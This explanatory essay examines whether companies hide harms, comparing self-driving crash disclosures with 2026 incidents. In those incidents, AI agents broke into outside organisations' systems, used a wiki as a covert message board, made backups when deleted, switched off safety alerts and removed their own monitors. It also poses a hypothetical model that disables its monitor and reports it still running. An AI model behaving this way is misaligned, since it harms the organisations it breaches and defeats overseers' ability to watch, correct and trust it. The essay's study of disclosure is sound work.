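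An unnamed person who knew the case told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data had probably affected the verdict significantly. If so, losing the recording hurt Tesla more than producing it would have, especially if Tesla is right that the recording favours it. But the family might never have found the recording. They say they refused a lot of money that Tesla offered for a confidential settlement. Tesla had settled at least four similar cases before trial.

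A judge in a separate Florida case was harsher on Tesla, finding that it had wilfully or deliberately disregarded court orders to hand over documents about vehicle tests (CleanTechnica, 2025). The court issued the orders in September and November 2023. Tesla produced 123,000 pages of the documents in July 2025, four days before a hearing on whether to punish it for the delay.

Tesla has also filed crash reports late. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit because Tesla had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened, although most of the reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla the following month, listed more than 120 of these reports. NHTSA also asked in the letter about crashes that customers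 had told Tesla about but that Tesla may never have reported.

Even if NHTSA found violations, the fine might not deter Tesla. If 120 reports were each 100 days late, the daily penalties would total more than $330 million. But if NHTSA treated the violations as one related series, the law would cap the fine at $139 million, or about half a day of Tesla's revenue.

Tesla also keeps much of what it reports to NHTSA out of public view. The order lets companies ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was somewhere the system was designed to work, and the written account of the crash. According to a 2026 analysis by Electrek, Tesla redacts all three in virtually all of its driver-assistance reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their written accounts. The redactions keep evidence from customers and outside researchers, but NHTSA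 still sees the full reports. Tesla says the information is commercially confidential.

Tesla's robotaxis began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, and Tesla was the only operator to redact every account of its crashes. Outsiders could judge the cars only by the number of crashes. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) calculated that they crashed about four times as often as human drivers, but could not determine who had caused the crashes. In May 2026, Tesla released all 17 accounts. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* found that the self-driving system was not at fault in most of the crashes, though it considered a few worrying. At least two happened while a remote operator was driving the car, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

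According to the unravelling argument, a company whose crashes are mostly harmless will publish the details so that people don't assume the worst. Tesla kept such details private for most of a year. It may have had a blanket policy of redacting crash reports, or it may have cared more about hiding the few bad crashes than about getting credit for the rest. Outsiders therefore cannot infer from Tesla's other redactions that those crashes were bad.

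### Waymo publishes, and has crashes too

Waymo publishes its mileage and a downloadable list of its crashes. By September 2025, its cars had driven 127 million miles without anyone at the wheel, and Waymo calculated that they had about 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same cities. Waymo's own researchers chose the human benchmark and wrote much of the research, but outsiders can check the crash list against the reports in NHTSA's database.

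In 2022, Waymo sued the California DMV to keep parts of its permit application private, including how it handles emergencies and analyses crashes. It argued that these were trade secrets, and a judge ruled in its favour. A company can therefore be open about its crashes while keeping secret how it investigates them.

Regulators have also repeatedly found faults in Waymo's cars, or prompted it to find them. It recalled its software in February 2024, after two of its cars had hit the same towed pickup truck within minutes of each other, and again that June, after a car hit a telephone pole. In May 2025, it announced a recall covering 1,212 cars over collisions with gates and chains, which NHTSA had been investigating for a year. (These recalls were software updates, and Waymo had usually installed them before the announcement.)

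The most serious dispute was about school buses, which drivers in the United States must not pass while children are getting on or off. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times, including at least five times after Waymo had changed its software to prevent this. The district had video from cameras on the buses. It asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo declined. In December, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars. More violations followed, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation in January 2026.

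That same month, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, and the child had minor injuries. Waymo said that it contacted NHTSA the same day and that the car had braked from 17 miles an hour to less than 6 before impact. NHTSA opened an investigation. Unlike Cruise, Waymo gave the regulator and the public its account before anyone accused it of hiding what happened, and it kept its permits, but the child's injuries were also much less severe than those of the woman in San Francisco.

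In February 2026, Waymo was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week. It raised $16 billion that month at a valuation of $126 billion.

### How much five companies can tell us

These cases seem to give only limited support to the idea that openness helps developers win. Cruise, Uber and TuSimple left the race and Waymo leads it, but only Cruise has admitted giving a regulator a false record. That makes it the one clear concealer, and it is uncertain how much of its loss was due to concealment. Uber's best-documented failing in Tempe was taking shortcuts on safety, and TuSimple reported its crash and disputed the cause. A judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had hidden the Benavides recording on purpose.

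Even if openness made no difference, the most open of five equally matched companies would have a one in five chance of coming first. The five were also unevenly matched. Google began work on self-driving cars in 2009, four years before Cruise was founded, and Alphabet could afford to wait more than a decade for revenue. GM and Uber had less money to spare.

Companies with no known record of concealment also dropped out. Argo AI closed in 2022 after its backers, Ford and Volkswagen, stopped funding it. Starsky Robotics, a self-driving truck company that had made safety its priority, closed in 2020, and its founder complained that investors preferred impressive new features to safety work. EVXL lists Zoox, Aurora and Nuro alongside Waymo as companies that publish detailed crash accounts, but all three are much smaller than Waymo, so openness has not been enough to win.

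Good results may also make a company open, as the unravelling argument implies. Waymo may publish its crash data because its cars compare well with human drivers. A better test of its honesty would be how it handled a finding that threatened the whole business, but no such finding is publicly known.

Tesla's position depends partly on regulation. Cruise needed a permit to operate in California, so the DMV could close its business there in a day. Tesla needed no such permit to sell Autopilot to drivers, who remain legally responsible. A regulator or court can order Tesla to recall cars or pay damages, but it can keep selling cars in the meantime. Similar conduct could therefore force one company out of the race and cost another a few hours of revenue.

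Tesla's robotaxis, at least, have not overtaken Waymo's. That may be because the companies chose different technology. Waymo's cars use laser sensors and detailed maps, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras so that it can sell the same system cheaply in millions of cars. If Tesla eventually wins, it may be because of its lower costs rather than its secrecy about crashes.

### Why crashes are hard to hide

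Developers who conceal harm do worse when they are more likely to be exposed before the race ends, so self-driving cars should be one of the worst technologies in which to hide a danger. A crash happens at a known time and place, usually injures someone who can complain, and brings police and firefighters to the scene. The damaged cars remain as evidence, and several agencies may question the company separately and compare its answers. By contrast, a patient who had a heart attack while taking Vioxx could not tell whether the drug had caused it.

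| Company | What came out | Who revealed it | Time after the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | The car had dragged the woman | Another agency told the California DMV | About 3 weeks |
| TuSimple | The truck had obeyed an old command | A newspaper | 4 months |
| Uber | A manager had warned of frequent accidents | A news site | 9 months |
| Tesla | The company had received the crash recording | A hacker working for the plaintiffs | 5 years and 6 months |

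The crashes became public much sooner than the companies' internal evidence about them. Witnesses could see that a Tesla had hit a parked SUV, but only the car's computer had recorded what the software detected. Tesla sold millions of cars in the five and a half years before that recording came out. A race could be over in that time, even in an industry where accidents happen in public.

Cameras do not remove this problem, because the developer usually owns the most informative footage. Austin's school district could challenge Waymo with video from its own buses, but the Benavides family needed a hacker to extract the data from Tesla's system. He told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls so much that he could not do it today.

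## What have AI companies disclosed, and when?

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all confirmed that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems during training or testing. Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The companies acknowledged these incidents even though this kind of harm should be much easier to hide than harm caused by self-driving cars. An intrusion may leave only a few lines in a log that nobody reads, whereas there is usually a witness and a damaged car when a self-driving car hits someone.

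A developer takes time to learn what its agents did, and then more time to tell anyone. Only the second delay can be concealment, because a company can't hide what it doesn't know. The first may come from weak monitoring or a preference for not looking.

| Developer and system entered | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned of its role | What prompted disclosure |
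|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Late July | By 30 July, except one it could not reach | 30 July | A review that followed OpenAI's announcement |
| OpenAI, RubyGems | May | Unclear | Apparently not before September | About 12 September | Outside researchers and a newspaper |
| OpenAI, a German wiki | From May | Weeks before 4 September | Unclear | 4 September | Outside researchers and a news agency |
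| OpenAI, Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September | OpenAI's own review |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | About 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face had announced the attack |
| Google, three companies | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | After nearly two months | A newspaper's question |

### Did OpenAI take ten days or one?

Reports differ on how long OpenAI took to tell Hugging Face because they count from different dates. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, counts from an attack on 11 July. *The Courtesy Regime*, an essay on how AI companies disclose such failures, dates the whole campaign from 9 to 13 July. The delay was eleven days from the start of the campaign and seven days from its end.

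But for most of that time, OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI contacted it that day to ask about the attack. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again about stolen passwords and keys that its internal investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI realised it was investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public the next day.

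OpenAI therefore seems not to have hidden its role in the attack once it understood that role. It is harder to explain why the company found out so late. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's technical report says that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. A team that notices a warning and carries on with the tests is cutting corners, but it is concealing evidence only if it keeps the warning from people who would have stopped the tests.

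OpenAI also asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the attack. Their analysis was 91 pages long, and OpenAI's was 37. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. This excluded the May incidents at RubyGems and the German wiki, which the public did not yet connect with OpenAI.

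A Reuters report, published by NDTV as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, cites four people who said that some inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, resisted efforts to widen the investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. If the four people are right, some at OpenAI may have been wilfully ignorant of what else its agents had done. A narrow brief can also have an innocent purpose, such as speed, and this one let the two organisations publish within about five weeks.

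### The email to Australia

On 23 November, the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach of a statistics portal run by Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct who knew what. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) gives 18 June, the date in San Francisco.) OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after the Hugging Face attack led the company to review its past training and evaluation runs.

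OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach but about 29 days after the latest date on which OpenAI could have learned of it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) uses the second interval when it says that OpenAI waited a month.

The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff noticed it a day and a half later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public a few days later.

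Australian officials were responsible for some of the later delay. One of the minister's staff worried that OpenAI might publish first, and the agency's head of information security said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publicise the breach unless both sides consented. A hacked organisation may have its own reasons to keep quiet, so the public may not find out about a breach even after the victim has been told.

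OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, the week after the company published a written apology. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, but had learned that it is better to share partial information. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

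OpenAI disclosed a breach that its victim had not noticed and might never have. But it did so less than a week after Reuters reported that outside researchers were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised AI agents and had found OpenAI's. The chance of exposure had risen by then, so a company acting only out of self-interest might also have written to Australia.

The email also came shortly after a product launch. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra in the first days of September, about three weeks after it recorded the Medicare breach and a week before it told anyone in Australia. This timing is consistent with OpenAI holding back bad news until after the launch, but also with it slowly working through a backlog, as Altman has said it was. Internal messages showing when the investigators finished, and whether anyone mentioned the launch, could help establish which explanation is right.

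### When outsiders knew first

The researchers in the Reuters report found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German website for programmers. OpenAI's agents had been using it as a message board since May. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the activity for weeks but kept quiet while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. The researchers also saw that OpenAI employees visited the site repeatedly after the episode.

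OpenAI confirmed the incident a day after the story appeared. According to LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*, the company said its disclosure practices needed "to expand for this new phase of model capabilities". NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI later said it had not disclosed the activity because it did not consider it a security incident and had already reported similar behaviour.

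That may be a good reason not to write another research paper, but it hardly justifies not telling the website's moderator. The moderator began deleting the agents' pages in June, and the agents responded by making backups. If OpenAI knew this and did not contact the moderator, it withheld information from the person who most needed it, even if AI researchers would have learned nothing new.

On 12 May, a member of the security staff at RubyGems, a library of reusable software packages, announced an attack on it. RubyGems did not know who was responsible. Four months later, researchers published evidence that pointed to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, but said they had done so to reach the internet for harmless tasks and to collect public information, according to LB.ua's *В OpenAI повідомили про ще одну кібератаку здійснену її ШІ-агентами* (2026).

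The researchers said that OpenAI had never told RubyGems about the attack. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) suggests that either OpenAI had still not found the attack in its own records, or it knew and decided not to contact RubyGems. He thinks both are bad, but only the second would be concealment. The first is believable, since OpenAI had billions of runs to search.

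Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. That delay matters less if Google told the three companies at once, because they were best able to repair the damage.

*The Courtesy Regime* describes a British government evaluation that began on 25 July, in which evaluators counted 19 unauthorised actions. OpenAI said two involved its own models and the rest involved another laboratory's. When the essay appeared, that laboratory had not come forward or received any bad publicity.

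### Would they have come forward anyway?

Anthropic's disclosure is the best evidence that a developer will report harm that others have missed. After OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three occasions on which a model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. Two of the three organisations had not noticed. If Anthropic began the search only after that announcement, it found and published the incidents within nine days.

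The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic did not look for it until OpenAI's failure showed what to look for. By then, customers and journalists were likely to ask whether Anthropic's agents had done the same, and its incidents would seem less alarming beside OpenAI's. The outside company that had set up the tests incorrectly might also have discovered its own mistake. Anthropic's decision to publish still counts in its favour, but we can't tell what it would have done with the same findings at a time of less scrutiny.

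OpenAI has published enough dates for a rough comparison over time. On 16 September it released six reports of models behaving in ways it had not intended. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when OpenAI discovered each one. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* describes two later incidents, which OpenAI disclosed on 20 October.

| Date | What happened on that date | Published | Interval |
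|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May | OpenAI discovered several of the incidents | 16 September | 114 days |
| 9 July | OpenAI discovered another | 16 September | 69 days |
| 9 August | OpenAI discovered another | 16 September | 38 days |
| 3 October | An agent switched off safety alerts | 20 October | 17 days |
| 6 October | An agent removed its own monitor | 20 October | 14 days |

The delays in the first three rows shrink only because OpenAI published those reports on the same day. The drop to about two weeks between September and October is more informative. OpenAI had previously saved up incidents to publish together, so the earlier delays may reflect a habit rather than a wish to hide the incidents. But it changed the habit only after the Hugging Face attack and the stories about the wiki and RubyGems, which suggests that outside attention made it disclose sooner.

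The table also leaves out whatever OpenAI has not published. If the company had found ten incidents in May and released only the mildest, the intervals would be the same. OpenAI said that the six reports did not reflect the full range or severity of the incidents its new rules cover.

Those rules, set out in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, sort incidents into three groups. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases have no deadline. They include those where OpenAI may need to notify another organisation, and they are the most likely to have hurt someone. Both October incidents came out within twelve business days of happening.

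On 16 October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two of them critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. OpenAI disclosed them a month after the six milder cases. This order would contradict Altman's claim that OpenAI deals with the most severe incidents first only if OpenAI already knew about the critical ones in September, rather than finding them in October.

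By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. If many of them had noticed nothing, much of this disclosure was voluntary. However, a company might also disclose this much if it had decided that most of its secrets would come out anyway.

### What employees were free to say

The wiki story depended partly on insiders and partly on outside researchers. Two years earlier, in May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released most former employees from the promise.

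The following month, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies knew much more than the public about the risks of their systems, and that confidentiality agreements prevented staff from voicing concerns. They asked the companies to stop banning criticism, to let staff report dangers anonymously to the board and to regulators, and not to punish staff who went public after other methods had failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and that it valued rigorous debate.

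Companies also use such agreements to avoid ordinary embarrassment, so the agreements do not show that OpenAI was hiding a particular danger. But they could make hiding a danger more attractive. In the earlier example with 22 insiders, the 36 per cent chance that at least one would talk was just enough to make hiding the danger unprofitable. If an exit agreement halved each insider's chance of talking, the combined chance would fall to 20 per cent and hiding it would become profitable.

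Former employees of Meta, which also develops AI models, have made more specific claims, though these concern social media and virtual reality. In September 2025, two former researchers told a US Senate subcommittee that Meta's lawyers had interfered with research showing harm to children in its virtual-reality products. Meta called the allegations nonsense and said they were based on selectively leaked documents. It also said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since 2022.

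Two months later, a filing in a lawsuit by American school districts described an experiment that Meta began in 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta ended the project without publishing the results. According to the filing, one employee worried that this would look like tobacco companies keeping quiet about the harm cigarettes cause. Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed. That explanation would be more convincing if Meta had also dropped similarly flawed studies with favourable results.

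In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about how safe its platforms were for children, and ordered it to pay $375 million, less than a day of its revenue. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, 70 per cent of it from Meta. Meta said it would appeal against both verdicts. Neither jury had to decide the former researchers' allegation that Meta's lawyers had suppressed research.

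### What investors hear about

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Chincholikar and Chawla examined securities filings made after AI incidents and found that companies rarely mention specific incidents (cited in Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, *Whose Risks Count?*, 2026).

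This does not show that the companies hid the incidents. Researchers can study only incidents they know about, so these had not stayed secret. Most were probably also too small to matter to investors in a very large company. A company is free to leave out an incident that ruins somebody's life if it would not change what a reasonable investor would pay for a share.

Allmendinger and colleagues checked, for 1,901 incidents, whether the company's filings mentioned that kind of harm at all, either before the incident or in the next filing. In half of the cases, the filings did not mention it. Companies had warned in advance about the kind of harm involved in 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security faults, but in only 2 per cent of incidents that harmed society at large.

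In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned of the first kind of harm in its filings but not the second. Alphabet might lose customers over an offensive chatbot, whereas the Turkish news sites bore most of the loss from the search changes.

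Investors also learn little from a warning about whether the harm has already happened. In 2023, 12 per cent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, named AI as a material risk. By 2025, 72 per cent did. Yet only about 1 per cent of the incidents led a company to revise its warnings to mention the incident. Allmendinger and colleagues note that warnings about cybersecurity became less predictive of later breaches after official guidance in 2011 led companies to include them regardless of their exposure. If almost every company gives the same warning, a company that knows of a real danger can give it too without revealing what it knows.

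These studies show that the duty to inform investors seldom leads companies to describe harm to other people. They cannot show how candid OpenAI was with investors, because it was not publicly listed and filed no such reports.

### What did disclosure cost?

OpenAI and Anthropic published a great deal that embarrassed them. OpenAI admitted in its technical report that training had sometimes rewarded its agents for exploiting their environment and that staff had missed warnings. It paused some of its training in August to add safety measures and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The two companies' behaviour suggests that a race does not always make developers hide what they find.

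OpenAI said around the beginning of October that it was spending more than $500,000 a day, or more than $180 million a year at that rate, to search its records for further incidents, using about 7,000 specialised chips. Kwon also said that the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to making models behave as intended had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". A rival that did not look for incidents could use that many chips to build its next model.

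It is harder to tell whether disclosure drove away either company's customers or investors. OpenAI delayed its public share offering, but a company can do that for many reasons. Anthropic was still preparing to go public in November, so its July disclosures had not shut it out of the stock market. Google, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported incidents, so a customer who wanted to punish OpenAI could not easily find a major developer that had reported none.

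Disclosure may even have helped the companies. *The Courtesy Regime* discusses the suspicion that a company is advertising its model when it reveals that the model broke into a well-defended firm. The essay largely accepts this criticism and concludes that companies will more readily volunteer failures that make a model look powerful than failures that make its developer look careless.

OpenAI's record partly fits the idea that companies are quicker to disclose incidents that make their models look skilled. It took a day to announce its role in the elaborate attack on Hugging Face, but a month to tell Australia about a breach that Kwon called "not super-sophisticated". However, Hugging Face had already gone public, which is enough to explain the faster response. Anthropic is a clearer exception, because its announcement stressed that the organisations its models entered had been poorly protected,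 which did little to make the models look skilled.

Investors may also be more forgiving of companies that have warned them. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study by Jiang and colleagues that found share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. This would make it easier for companies to admit a danger early, though it might also reward the vague warnings that nearly all of them now give.

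Most of the 2026 incidents were also less damaging to disclose than a danger found late in a product's development. OpenAI did not have to withdraw anything from sale when it admitted that its agents had entered the Medicare portal, and it could repair its testing systems while still earning money from its existing models. A developer that finds a serious fault just before a launch has to choose between disclosing it and going ahead with the launch. Because these incidents only test whether a company will accept embarrassment, they do not show whether it would give up its place in the race to disclose a danger.

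GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to that choice, because OpenAI gave up a planned release over its own test results. The company did not have to share those results with anyone outside before the launch. But users would soon have seen the model continue tasks without permission, and after a summer of break-ins they would have been watching for it. OpenAI therefore had good reason to expect exposure within weeks, and even a developer that did not care about harm might have made the same decision. The case would have been a harder test if the danger had taken years to appear.

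## Which institutions make hiding harder?

If a danger takes years to appear, or its victims never learn the cause, someone has to look for it or an insider has to talk. Governments have tried to bring this about with reporting duties, inspections, whistleblower protections and public registers. In the earlier calculation, these measures raise the chance of exposure, the loss that follows it, or both.

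### The duty to report

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to report certain incidents. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final version of the state's RAISE Act, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act.

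| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe one has occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
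| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Same as New York | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | Same as New York | January 2027 |
| EU, Article 55 | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 |

The states define a critical safety incident in the same way. The definition covers deaths and injuries that follow the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. It also covers harm from certain catastrophes, such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model, that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring also counts if the deception shows a materially higher risk of such a catastrophe.

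Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the AI break-ins so far has clearly met this definition, so the length of the deadline matters less than it seems. OpenAI took about 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. That would have missed both California's and New York's deadlines, but the breach hurt nobody and probably did not count under either law.

The state fines are also small. If the prize in the earlier example is worth $1 billion, hiding a danger brings in $350 million, and a fine of $1 million would hardly affect the decision even if exposure were certain. The EU's maximum fine, which cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* also reports, would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. That alone would make hiding unprofitable if the chance of exposure were above 58 per cent. The state fines apply only to developers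 with revenues above $500 million, though smaller developers that train equally large models must report too.

A reporting duty can still hurt a concealer in other ways, as the criminal charge over Cruise's written report showed. Some evidence suggests that such duties also protect the public. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, compared American states before and after they required companies to tell people when their personal data had been stolen. They estimated that the laws cut identity theft from such breaches by about 6 per cent.

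Those laws work by getting information to the people at risk, whereas the AI laws mainly get it to officials. All three states exempt incident reports from public records requests and plan to publish only anonymised yearly summaries. This confidentiality makes honest reporting less damaging for the developer, but customers and rivals will learn little unless officials act on the reports.

### A danger that has hurt nobody

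Suppose that three weeks before a launch, engineers discover that a new model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it and then reports that the software is still running. The model has not hurt anyone. Under the state laws, the developer's duty depends on how the engineers discovered the behaviour. If they were running a test designed to provoke it, the behaviour does not count as a critical safety incident. If they came across it in ordinary work, the developer must report it only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the developer is the first to judge.

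The exemption for tests has a sensible purpose, because a duty to report whatever a test reveals could discourage developers from testing. But it also means that the most careful developers, who deliberately test for deception, don't have to report what they find in those tests.

Less dramatic dangers are even further from the definition. If the engineers found that the model often tells people with heart attack symptoms to go back to bed, they probably wouldn't have to report it. Even after release, the deaths would happen one at a time, and the definition of catastrophe requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident.

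Other parts of the state laws may cover a late finding. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send officials a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about these risks, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. A developer that had assessed the monitoring fault as a catastrophic risk would therefore break the law if it launched the model with a reassuring summary. But developers decide which assessments to carry out, and they may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets.

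In Europe, a serious incident is one that leads to death or injury, disrupts critical infrastructure, infringes fundamental rights or seriously harms property. Fischer and Presta note that the European Commission has added cybersecurity breaches in non-binding guidance. A fault that stays inside the developer's laboratory has done none of these things. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, under which developers give the AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models when they release it. As in the American states, the launch may lead a developer to disclose a finding that did not count as an incident when its engineers made it.

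### What the AI Office asked OpenAI

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than a month after gaining the power to do so. It asked developers about security, testing by outside experts and monitoring of models on the market.

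OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies requests. On 6 November, it asked them about the incidents themselves (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026, cited in Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that it asked how many there had been, which kinds had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices.

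Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed reports but that the Commission still lacked a full picture. She said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

Virkkunen described information requests as the usual first step and said an investigation could follow, but Fischer and Presta and several news outlets write that the AI Office opened an investigation. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reported in October that the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty.

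A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI did not formally report the RubyGems incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The article presents this as a failure to follow the rules, but adds that the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, agree that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, but warn that developers may not have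 to report future incidents. Fischer and Presta doubt that even that attack qualified. If the official is right, a developer that finds a dangerous tendency during testing does not have to report it unless the model escapes and affects the EU market.

### What federal law leaves out

A September 2026 Reuters explainer published by CNA found no general duty in American federal law to disclose dangerous behaviour by an AI model. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state requires companies to tell people about certain thefts of personal data. But if a test reveals alarming behaviour without leaking data, harming customers or costing investors money, the company may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

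The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue a company that deceives consumers, for example by advertising safeguards it knows do not work. Falsely reassuring consumers is therefore riskier for a company than saying nothing.

One federal bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight, when they discover it. This bill comes closer than the other rules and proposals here to covering the monitoring fault. Another proposal would let the secretary of commerce demand evidence that companies are taking reasonable care to prevent harm. Neither had become law by mid-September. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly required companies to report a break-in by their AI agents.

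State law may fill part of this gap, because most large developers operate nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard. But their similarity also means that they have the same gaps.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A reporting duty relies on the developer to disclose evidence of harm, whereas an inspector can look for it directly. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, these developers must each hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

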